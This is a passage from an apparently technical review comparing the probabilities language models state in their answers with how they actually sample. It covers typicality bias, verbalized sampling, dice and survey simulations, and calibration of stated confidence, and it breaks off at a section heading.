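The theoretical case for the method starts with human taste. Post-training usually includes a stage in which raters compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this *typicality bias*, and they write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

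$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \epsilon(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u(x,y)$ is the real quality of the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its sequence probability under the base model, used to measure how typical the response is. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt.

Training then looks for the output distribution $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

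$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty. This objective equals a constant minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result of the training. Putting the biased reward into this formula gives

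$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. The noise term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Among responses of equal quality, the exponential factor cancels too. What remains is the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled, and $\gamma$ is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias at all. For answers of one token, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to $1/\gamma$.

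To check that the bias exists, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in about 52% to 62% of pairs. That evidence is weaker because those pairs were not matched for correctness, and better answers may be more predictable.

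These estimates don't determine $\gamma$, because it also depends on $\beta$, which differs between training runs. The HelpSteer estimates also use the *average* log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a response of $T$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the published formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but the corrected one gives only 1.19 for a 30-token joke. Typicality bias could still contribute to mode collapse, but for long responses it might sharpen the distribution much less than the published formula implies.

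Preference training also explains only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, a family of open models. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. So about 70% of the loss came before preference training, and the derivation doesn't cover it. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% throughout.

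### When the order survives

Suppose that a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $\gamma = 3$. If the answers are equally good, cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The probabilities change a lot, but their order stays the same, because raising positive numbers to a positive power preserves their order.

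This gives a theoretical reason to read a stated distribution as a ranking. If a chatbot's stated numbers matched the base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they would be very different from how often it gives each answer, but they would still rank the answers correctly.

The order can change when quality differs. Answer B overtakes a more typical answer A if its advantage in quality, $u$, is greater than

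$$(\alpha + \beta)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

With base probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and $\gamma = 3$, the threshold is about $1.53\beta$. The last column shows what happens if B is better than the other two answers by $2\beta$:

| Answer | Base model | After training, equal quality | After training, B better by $2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
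| B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Post-training is meant to make such changes by moving probability towards better answers. So for a factual question with one right answer, the base model's order is a poor guide to the chatbot's.

Even among equally good answers, sharpening can change the order if they have different numbers of wordings. If answer A has one wording with a base probability of 0.3 and answer B has four with 0.1 each, B is ahead in the base model, at 0.4 to 0.3. Cubing turns A's 0.3 into 0.027 and each of B's wordings into 0.001, for a total of 0.004, so A ends up nearly seven times as likely as B. This happens because sharpening acts on whole responses, so the result about order holds for exact strings. It carries over to answers only if their probability is spread over wordings in much the same way, as it is for the names of US states but not for jokes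 and stories.

### A proof that a list could hold the right numbers

Zhang and colleagues also prove that prompts like theirs "can approximate" the base model's distribution. The proof assumes complete mode collapse, meaning that the model always gives the same reply to a given prompt. For an ordinary prompt, that reply is the base model's most likely response. For a prompt that asks only for a list, it is one fixed list of $k$ entries, and a user who picks one uniformly at random gets each with probability $1/k$. If the list also states a probability $p_i$ for each entry $y_i$, a user who picks according to those probabilities gets $y_i$ with probability $p_i$.

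In the last step, the proof lets the list contain every possible response and sets

$$p_i = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Picking from the list now reproduces the base model exactly. But this equation is a choice that doesn't follow from the assumptions about the model. The argument would also work with a uniform distribution or the results of an opinion poll in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So the proof shows that a list with numbers can represent the base model's distribution, while a plain list of distinct items can't. It gives no reason to think that a model writes those numbers rather than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction assumes an accurate model.

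They add that if every stated number is within $\varepsilon$ of the base probability, then the distribution that results from picking a response is also within $\varepsilon$ of the base distribution. This guarantee means little for long responses, because their base probabilities are so small that even a tiny $\varepsilon$ can be many times larger. The proof also requires the list to include every possible joke, and a list of five falls far short of that.

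### Naming a US state

Whether models write numbers that resemble the base model's distribution is therefore an empirical question. The best evidence is the US-state experiment described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1 as well as Claude 4 Sonnet. Besides the stated distributions and the 500 single answers, they collected ten plain lists from each model, which amount to a uniform distribution because each state appears once. They compared all three with the frequencies of state names in RedPajama's roughly 900 million web documents. The table gives the KL divergence from the web frequencies, where lower is closer:

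| Source of the distribution | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| Plain lists (uniform) | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Single answers | 14.886 | 16.160 |

The stated probabilities are about 70% closer to the web frequencies than a uniform distribution is, so they clearly carry information about which states are prominent. The match is good but not exact. If two answers were equally common, a model that stated 73% and 27% would have a divergence of roughly 0.12. The stated probabilities are also averages of ten lists, which evens out the errors of any one list.

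The same numbers describe the models' own behaviour very poorly. Claude answered "California" in about 95% of single runs, and GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in about half. In the researchers' chart, no average stated probability is above 0.15. This gap alone means that Claude's stated distribution has a KL divergence of at least about 1.7 from its own answers, about 14 times its divergence from the web frequencies. The prompt asked for the probability of each response "relative to the full distribution". If that means the distribution of the chatbot's own replies, the number for California was too low by a factor of at least six.

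The experiment did not measure a base model, so it doesn't show that the stated probabilities describe one. Web frequency is a stand-in, as Zhang and colleagues say, for how the base model would respond to "Name a US state", which is the quantity in their theory. The count also appears to include other uses of the same words. The states in the chart seem to run from most to least frequent, starting with New York, California and Washington. Washington state has only about a quarter of the population of Texas, so it presumably ranks high largely because of mentions of the capital and the first president. The order also doesn't fit the sharpening theory well. If these counts were the base probabilities and all states were equally good answers, post-training should have made New York the most common answer, but Claude's most common answer was California.

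A model could also come close to the web frequencies without any record of them, just by assuming that people write more about large and famous states. A list of state populations would have been a more demanding baseline than a uniform distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept on a simple task. (They also tested simulated dice rolls, where the right distribution is common knowledge.)

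The numbers may also change with the length of the list. The version of Zhang and colleagues' paper submitted to the ICLR conference has an illustration with California at 0.25, Alaska at 0.17, Maine at 0.15, Vermont at 0.12 and South Dakota at 0.11. These can't be web frequencies, since South Dakota comes last of the fifty states in the later chart. They don't resemble Claude's single answers either. One illustration is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a model asked for a few varied answers will write numbers that look reasonable for a short list.

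### The very large KL figures

Measured by KL divergence, Claude's single answers appear to be over 130 times as far from the web frequencies as its stated probabilities are. Most of that ratio comes from how the researchers handled zeros. They do not specify the direction of the divergence or how they treated states that a model never named, but the sizes of the figures narrow down the possibilities.

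If $P$ is the web frequencies and $Q$ is the shares among single answers, $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is at most the logarithm of one over the smallest web frequency. That limit would be 6.9 even if the rarest state had only 0.1% of the mentions. Figures of 14.886 and 16.160 are therefore possible only for $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, and the researchers must have replaced the zeros in $Q$ with a tiny number to keep it finite. A value of around $10^{-10}$ would fit.

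That value then decides the result. If the states that Claude never named make up 84% of the web mentions, every tenfold reduction in the replacement value adds

$$0.84 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.9$$

to the divergence. A replacement value of one in a thousand, which is reasonable after 500 runs, would bring Claude's figure below 3. Its single answers would still be much further from the web frequencies than its stated probabilities, so the main finding holds. The ratio of 130 has no meaning of its own.

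The paper's comparison with a uniform distribution has a related problem. It reports that Claude's single answers are 0.892 from uniform, but any distribution that gives one of fifty states 95% is more than 3.5 from a uniform distribution over all fifty. A value of 0.892 would result from measuring against a uniform distribution over only three states, apparently the three that Claude named.

The same caution applies to a larger test with 40 questions of this kind, such as naming a chemical element or a European country. The average KL divergence from web frequencies was 14.43 for single answers, 4.27 for plain lists and 3.50 for lists with probabilities. The researchers calculated these figures from how often each answer appeared in the lists, not from the stated probabilities. The results are therefore evidence that verbalized sampling produces a wider range of answers, but not that the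 probabilities it states are accurate.

### Countries, programming languages and weighted estimates

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes an appendix in which Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to countries and programming languages. They correlate the stated probability of each answer with its frequency in a corpus. Jhang points out that this target is the relative frequency of an answer, not the probability that an event will occur.

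A high correlation would support reading the stated probabilities as a ranking of how common the answers are in text, but unlike a low KL divergence, it couldn't show that the values are accurate. This kind of check works only where someone can list the answers and count how often each appears in text, which isn't possible for new jokes.

Jhang's own experiment is another way to check whether the numbers add anything to the list. Models read about an everyday scene and judged how likely a hypothesis was, before and after learning one more fact. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In one condition, the models wrote five candidate estimates with weights that summed to 1. Jhang then measured how far the combined estimate moved in the right direction after the new fact.

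In 14 of 15 model configurations, the weighted average moved further than the plain average of the candidates, and the candidate with the highest weight moved further still. With Gemma 31B, an open model from Google, the plain average moved 6.98 points less than a single direct estimate, the weighted average moved 2.85 points less, and the top candidate moved 0.64 points more. The models gave more weight to the candidates that responded most to the evidence, so the weights weren't arbitrary. This doesn't show that the weights are calibrated, because the dataset records only whether a fact should raise or lower the probability, and a bigger movement isn't necessarily more accurate.

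### Seven definitions of "probability"

If models worked out the number that a prompt defines, then changing the definition should change the numbers in predictable ways. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, but they looked at the effect on the responses. The differences between the definitions are easy to see with the joke of 30 tokens from earlier, whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8:

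| What the prompt asks for | Correct value for the joke |
|---|---|
| How likely the response would be, from 0 to 1 | 0.0012 |
| Its probability relative to the full distribution | 0.0012 |
| The same as a percentage | 0.12% |
| Its relative likelihood, from 0 to 1 | Depends on what it is relative to |
| How representative or typical it is, from 0 to 1 | No fixed value |
| Perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) | 1.25 |
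| Negative log-likelihood of the whole response | 6.7 |

Unlike the others, perplexity and negative log-likelihood are lower for more likely responses, so sorting the responses from highest to lowest value would reverse the intended order.

The researchers tested the definitions with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems and on questions with many valid answers. They scored the poems for diversity and quality, and the answers for coverage, precision and KL divergence. No definition was best overall. The explicit wording, "relative to the full distribution", tended to work best with the standard prompt, and the wording about typicality often worked best over several turns. Every definition produced more diverse poems than the baseline prompts did.

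The most natural explanation is that the benefit doesn't depend on what the number means. Asking for any score of this kind may be enough to make a model produce responses that range from common to rare. The result doesn't show whether the models wrote different numbers under different definitions, or whether those numbers were correct. Researchers could test their accuracy directly on an open model by calculating the true perplexity of each response and comparing it with the stated one.

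The definitions also vary between the paper's experiments. The requested number is a probability relative to the full distribution in the standard prompt, a typicality score called "confidence" in the multi-turn prompt, and how likely each reply would be in the donation experiment's prompt. Pooling numbers from these prompts as if they measured one quantity would be a mistake.

### Asking for improbable answers

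The prompt can also limit the stated probabilities. For example, a user can ask for responses that each have a probability below 0.1, and lower the limit to get more unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues tried limits from 0.9 down to 0.001 on poems, stories and jokes. Diversity generally rose as the limit fell, with no change to the temperature or any other setting.

The ceilings changed the output, so the models must have treated the number as something other than a sequence probability, most likely as a scale of how typical a response is. On that scale, "below 0.01" tells the model to be more unusual than "below 0.1" does. A ceiling on sequence probability should have had almost no effect. The 30-token joke has a sequence probability of 0.0012, which is already below both 0.1 and 0.01. A 200-token story with the same geometric mean has a sequence probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and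 practically any story that a model could write is below every ceiling in the experiment.

This is some evidence that smaller numbers go with less typical responses, at least from one prompt to another. The researchers did not check whether responses under a ceiling of 0.01 appear in fewer than 1% of ordinary runs, or whether the numbers within a single list put its entries in the right order. The closest they came to testing order was measuring the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate on factual questions.

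Lowering the ceiling had a different effect on questions with a limited set of answers. GPT-4.1 covered the largest share of valid answers with a ceiling near 0.1, and slightly fewer at 0.01. Precision was highest at 0.9 and generally declined as the ceiling fell, so some of the extra variety was wrong answers. Below 0.01, the models often returned nothing, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers.

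Those empty lists suggest that the models interpreted the numbers more literally here. Fifty states with less than 0.01 each would have a total probability below 0.5, so no complete distribution over the states can satisfy that ceiling. A model that treated the numbers as shares of a whole could list only the rarest states, or none if the ceiling were low enough. The models never ran out of stories, because a stranger one can always be written.

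## Why can a model describe a distribution that it does not sample from?

A chatbot asked for the odds on a fair die will give each face a probability of 1/6, but if asked to roll the die, it will very likely answer "4". In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks of this kind, such as flipping a coin or picking a Shakespeare play, and told them to reply with only the result. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Each model rolled a 4 and flipped heads all ten times. In example chats about these tasks, the same models described the correct distributions.

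The study also recorded the average token probability of the results that the models gave:

| Task | Correct value | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, "fair" or "random" | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, "fair" or "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

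Asking for randomness helped with the plays but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek's cards, where the model settled on the seven of hearts. DeepSeek also rolled five 4s in a row, which is unlikely given its reported token probabilities. At an average probability of 0.3, this would happen about once in 400 attempts, so something else may have shaped its answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger dice test in their paper on verbalized sampling, with 600 rolls for each prompting method. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.926 when models rolled once per reply, 0.058 when they wrote plain lists of rolls, and 0.027 when they wrote lists with probabilities. A fair die would show a divergence of about 0.004 over 600 rolls by chance. Switching from single rolls to plain lists accounts for 97% of the improvement, probably because each roll in a list can depend on the earlier ones,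 so a model that has just written "4" can write a different number next. This evens out the totals but doesn't make the rolls random. A model that wrote the numbers 1 to 6 in order in every reply would have a divergence of zero, even though its rolls would be completely predictable.

### When the prompt gives the odds

A model's output probabilities can be far from the correct ones even when the prompt gives the numbers needed to work them out. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) put the numbers in the prompt, which rules out the possibility that the model knows the odds, as it might for a die, but doesn't connect them with the request. In a typical item, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model fills in the colour. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when it should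 have been 50.3%.

The researchers tested twelve models on about 200,000 such items and recorded the token probabilities of the possible answers. On the marble items, GPT-4o was off by about 28 percentage points on average (a distance of 0.40 on their measure, which with two options is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in probability). A rule that always gives 100% to the more numerous colour would be off by 33 points, and one that always gives it 70% would be off by only 11. No model did as well as the 70% rule. On word problems with the same numbers, no model beat the 100% rule, though the GPT models also gave some of their probability to continuations that the researchers hadn't listed.

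This may not be a mistake. Someone who wants to guess the colour correctly as often as possible should always name the more common one, and developers train chatbots to give good answers. Lovering and colleagues argue that output probabilities should match the odds anyway, because a model that always recommends the same one of several hundred equally good restaurants harms the others. A strategy of naming the more common colour also doesn't explain all their results. When the prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, including the half in which white was more common. With white first, it tended to choose the more common colour. Other models tended to favour the second option. The choice and order of the words often affected the probabilities more than the numbers did.

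The marble test has no stated probabilities to compare with the token probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made that comparison with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the coin's probability of heads. Its token probabilities for a single flip were far from that figure, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in one reply or stated the distribution directly. The accurate stated distribution is unsurprising, since the model only had to copy a number from the prompt, but it is odd that the same number had so little influence on the single flip.

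### Why the description survives

A model can describe a fair die correctly as long as "1/6" is the most likely thing for it to write, but to roll the die fairly, it must give six different tokens equal probability when it answers. Mode collapse concentrates probability on a few outputs, so a collapsed model can still state the correct probabilities even though it can't roll fairly.

The sharpening formula from the previous section shows how far apart the two can end up. Suppose that a base model rolls a 4 with probability 0.30 and each other face with probability 0.14. Raising these to the power 6.7, which was the exponent for $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and rescaling them gives 4 a probability of

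$$\frac{0.30^{6.7}}{0.30^{6.7} + 5 \times 0.14^{6.7}} \approx 0.97$$

Now suppose this base model, when asked for the odds, writes "1/6" with probability 0.6 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.1. The same sharpening that distorted the distribution of its die rolls makes "1/6" practically certain, so its description of the die becomes more accurate.

Lovering and colleagues' data fit this account. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base versions, and on average only about half the entropy implied by the odds. But the base models' results don't prove that sharpening is the whole cause, because on the marble items these models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%. It's therefore hard to say how closely their choices between the colours would have followed the odds.

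Training also does little to correct how a model samples. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that a single random draw can't be right or wrong, and that only the whole collection can be. If a model is asked to roll a fair six-sided die, a rater has no reason to mark a single reply of "4" as wrong, but can mark down the claim that "each face has a probability of 1/4".

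### Flipping a coin by accepting and rejecting

Xiao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a method called *verbalized rejection sampling*, which is unrelated to verbalized sampling despite the similar name. It adapts a standard statistical technique for turning draws from a distribution that is easy to sample from into draws from a harder one. Suppose the aim is to simulate a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p = 0.3$.

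1. An ordinary random number generator flips a fair coin, which lands on 1 with probability $q = 0.5$. The result is the candidate.
2. The prompt gives the model the target probability, the probability for the fair coin and the candidate.
3. The model reasons about the case and replies "T" to accept the candidate or "F" to reject it.
4. The program keeps an accepted candidate, throws away a rejected one, and repeats the process until it has enough.

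The correct chance of accepting each candidate is

$$A(1) = \frac{p}{Mq}, \qquad A(0) = \frac{1-p}{M(1-q)}, \qquad M = \max\left(\frac{p}{q}, \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)$$

Here $M = 1.4$, so the model should accept every 0 and about 43% of the 1s. Of 100 candidates, about 50 are 0s and 50 are 1s. The model accepts all the 0s and about 21.4 of the 1s, so the share of 1s among the accepted candidates is 21.4 / 71.4, or 0.30.

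The researchers compared this with asking for a 0 or a 1. They used 101 values of $p$ from 0 to 1, four wordings of the target and 100 results for each combination. The table gives the average distance between the target and the share of 1s. Even a coin that landed on 1 with exactly the target probability would have an average distance of about 0.03 over 100 flips.

| Model | Direct request | Verbalized rejection sampling |
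|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.156 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Mentioning the probabilities of both outcomes, with outcome 0 first, halved Llama's error compared with mentioning only the probability of outcome 1, but the best wording varied by model. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help the other models.

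It may seem strange that the method works at all, because accepting 43% of the 1s is itself a biased coin flip. The answer is mostly that the model has less to get wrong. In the example, if it accepted 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share would be 0.346, so an error of 0.10 in its decision becomes an error of 0.046 in the result. If the model never errs when it should always accept, and its other acceptance probability is off by at most $c$, then with a fair coin as the source of candidates Xiao and colleagues' bound comes to

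$$|\tilde{p} - p| \le \frac{mc}{1 - mc}, \qquad m = \max(p, 1-p)$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the share of 1s that results. The protection is best near $p = 0.5$ and vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

The wording of the prompt also explains some of the improvement. When the researchers kept the prompt for Llama but made every candidate a 1, which removes the outside randomness, the error was 0.117, compared with 0.156 for direct requests and 0.061 with random candidates. The model often left $M$ out of its calculation of the acceptance probability. Instructing it to include $M$ fixed the arithmetic but raised the error to 0.182, which is worse than direct requests. So a model can calculate the correct acceptance probability and still accept at a different rate.

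The method has limited practical use because a program with a random number generator can simulate the biased coin itself, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only two-outcome distributions, and their theory doesn't carry over directly to distributions with more outcomes.

### Stated and simulated populations

The gap matters more when nobody has a formula for the right distribution. Many researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They can ask a model how a group would answer, or have it answer many times as a member of the group.

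Meister and colleagues tested five models on questions from US and international opinion surveys, and on how likely people said they were to read each of 235 books. The models had to match the answers of groups such as Democrats or women. The measure was *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

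It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no overlap. These are the averages:

| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would produce a distance of 0.363. The stated distributions did better than that and the token probabilities did worse, so someone who looked only at token probabilities would conclude that the models had learned nothing about public opinion. For GPT-4, much of the problem was that the token probabilities were too concentrated on a few options. Rescaling them with a temperature, which can't change their order, cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same correction helped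 Llama much less, reducing its distance from 0.495 to 0.469.

Some of the error in the middle column may be due to chance, since even thirty draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. If this sampling error combines with a model's other errors as independent errors do, it could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap between stating and listing, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's. Doing better than token probabilities is also an easy standard to meet. On the US surveys and the books, human annotators who guessed how other people would answer scored 0.250, and GPT-4's stated distributions scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues remark that nobody would base social science on such guesses.

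When a model gives thirty answers in one reply, it can see its earlier answers, so the reply is not equivalent to thirty separate runs. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stated distributions with answers collected in separate runs. Its human data come from economic games and a personality survey. The table gives Wasserstein distances from the human distribution, first for the stated distribution and then for the repeated runs. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

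| Task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Centaur-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 8.9 / 26.7 | 6.5 / 24.9 | 5.4 / 21.3 | 32.3 / 16.9 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 0.36 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.43 |
| Survey answer, from the person's 49 other answers | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.49 |
| Age, from personality scores | 5.9 / 3.7 | 5.3 / 7.2 | 1.9 / 1.7 | 15.7 / 5.2 |

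The first row is the cleanest comparison because every run of a game used the same prompt, which gave the rules and said nothing about the player. All 13 general-purpose models with both kinds of result did better when they stated the distribution than when they played the game repeatedly. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give away, nine of them had the same distance for their repeated runs, 25.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. The most likely explanation is that all nine gave away the same amount every time.

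In the last two rows, by contrast, repeated runs were closer to the human data for most models (12 of 13 for the 49 other answers and 11 of 13 for age). But each of these runs included information about a different real person, which made the answers more varied. The stated distribution came from a single question about the whole population. Because the two methods had different information, these exceptions are weak evidence that the models had become better at random choice.

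Models that rank high for their repeated runs also tend to rank high for their stated distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Centaur-70B is an exception. Its developers fine-tuned it on the choices people made in psychology experiments, and it ranked second among all 20 models for its repeated runs but last of 17 for its stated distributions. It had learned to vary its answers as people do but could not describe that variation. Results for the other models trained on human behaviour were mixed.

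### Accurate about the world, wrong about the model

A model can accurately describe a distribution over dice rolls or voters without sampling from it, because the description isn't a report of what the model would do. When GPT-4.1 states a probability of 1/6 for a roll of 4, the figure is right for a fair die. As a prediction of the model's own next roll, it would be too low by a factor of more than five, since the token probability was 0.924. The stated distributions over US states weren't reports of what the model would do either.

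For the same reason, a mismatch with sampled frequencies can't show that a stated distribution is wrong about people. The choice of method also changes what a survey study measures. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions, partly because token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is. Stated distributions are a sensible way to measure how accurately a model can describe what people think, but a poor way to find out which opinion a user will hear when asking the model a question. Finding that out requires asking the model that question. For simulating a realistic population, Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the distribution and using other software to draw random samples from it.

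### Asking for the distribution again

A stated distribution is one output, and another run may produce different numbers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They gave models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. They ran each prompt up to 20 times at a low temperature of 0.2, and repeated the exercise with restaurants and household products.

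The five destinations rated most likely were fairly stable across runs. Their average overlap between pairs of runs was 0.72, measured as the number of destinations in both top fives divided by the number in either. Two top fives that share four destinations would score 0.67. Nearly half of the pairs had identical top fives. The rest of the list kept changing. For trips from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave 19 destinations a probability above zero in one run and 32 over twenty runs, and for an 8B model the count rose from 29 to 100. A few runs are enough to find the destinations a model rates most likely, but those with small stated probabilities can appear in one run and be missing from the next. Higher temperatures made the top five less stable too.

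Switching models changed the answers far more than asking the same model again. For the same 20 traveller profiles, the 70B and 405B versions of Llama shared, on average, less than one of their top five destinations, and they agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the profiles. The researchers had no record of where such travellers really go, so they couldn't tell which model was closer. But when the models disagree on the most likely destination, at least one must be wrong, even if both give consistent answers when asked again.

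## Is stated confidence or token probability the better guide to whether an answer is right?

When a question has a known answer, a model's stated confidence and its output probability for the answer might each predict whether the model got it right. Researchers read the output probability from the token probabilities or estimate it by sampling. Which measure predicts better depends on the model, on whether the goal is calibration or ranking, and on the prompt used to read the token probabilities.

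### The first comparisons

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction. The confidence in each training example was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type, so an easy problem could get a low figure if most others of its type were hard. They tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the token probability of its answer. The token probability was much too low on these questions because the model divides its probability among the correct answers. On multiplication and division, the token probability was better, scoring 0.104. The stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as stating one fixed number for every problem (0.153).

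Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had just learned to write out its token probabilities. They concluded that it hadn't, because its stated confidence carried over better to questions with several answers. Stated confidence and token probability also did well on only partly overlapping types of multiplication and division problems. A simple statistical model using features such as the number of digits did worse than stated confidence on both tests, though only narrowly on one. So stated confidence seems to have contained some information that the answer's token probability lacked, at least after training.

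The next year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chatbots on three sets of factual questions without any fine-tuning. Most of these models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers ran each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer. For stated confidence, they had each model give either one guess or four guesses with probabilities, and kept the guess with the highest number. These are the averages over the three sets:

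| Model | ECE, sampled frequency | ECE, one stated guess | ECE, four stated guesses | AUC, sampled frequency | AUC, one stated guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 | 0.680 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 | 0.744 | 0.801 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.706 | 0.638 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 | 0.654 | 0.751 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 | 0.660 | 0.648 |

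AUC here means the area under a curve that shows accuracy as a model answers more questions, starting with its most confident answers. It is not AUROC. It rises when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but also when the model is more accurate overall.

When models gave four guesses, stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled frequency for every model. The evidence that stated confidence also ranks answers better is weaker. When models gave one guess, stated confidence had a higher AUC than sampled frequency for only three of the five models, and most of that advantage came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model may well repeat the same misconception in all ten runs, which would give a wrong answer a high sampled frequency. On the other two sets, the two measures' AUCs differed by at most 0.023 in either direction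 for those three models.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results for stated confidence. Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Their average AUROC over eight datasets ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering a set of school maths problems, it stated 100% every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, because 93.6% of the answers were right, but the wrong answers had the same stated confidence as the right ones.

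Agreement between repeated runs was a better guide to whether an answer was right than stated confidence. With GPT-3.5, the share of five runs that gave the same answer had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. On the maths problems, the figures were 0.927 and 0.548. In a separate comparison, methods based on token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.522 to 0.605, a gap that Xiong and colleagues call narrow.

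### What has changed since 2023

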